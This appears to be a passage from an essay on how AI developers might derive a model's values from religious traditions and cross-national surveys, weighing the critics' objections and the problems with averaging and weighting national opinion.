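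Critics argue that traditions contradict one another, so nobody can combine them into a single set of values. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, also objects to treating religion as a rule book. He thinks this suits Judaism, Christianity and Islam, with their scriptures, better than faiths that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. It also leaves out ritual, relationships and the untidy ways people live their religion. A company that extracts principles from every tradition may therefore still favour some and distort others.

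Altman's average can produce a view that no country holds. If 20 countries rate an act at 1 out of 10 and another 20 rate it at 9, the average is 5, or "somewhat justifiable". The weights are also contestable. Weighting by population would give India and China more than a third of the total, while weighting by country would give Iceland as much influence as India. An average is more defensible for acts such as theft, but the method of calculating it hardly matters there because countries mostly agree.

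Keane's criticism also applies to short labelled cases, but it doesn't rule out consultation. Religious leaders can point out cases that a developer has overlooked or labels that misrepresent their tradition, but nobody should treat their views as those of all its members. Surveys are better evidence of what members think, although they record only answers to brief questions.

Following local opinion everywhere isn't satisfactory either. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, and few developers would want an assistant's advice on that to depend on the average local answer. Ramezani and Xu say that language models should not prescribe ethics, and they used the surveys only to describe what people think.

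Labels for questions about what people in a country believe should come from people there. For the model's own advice and conduct, a developer can keep some answers the same everywhere and let others, such as how to greet a host in Hanoi, vary with the user's circumstances. Deciding which answers can vary is itself a moral judgement. The developer should publish that decision and the reasons for it, so that people in the countries concerned can challenge it.
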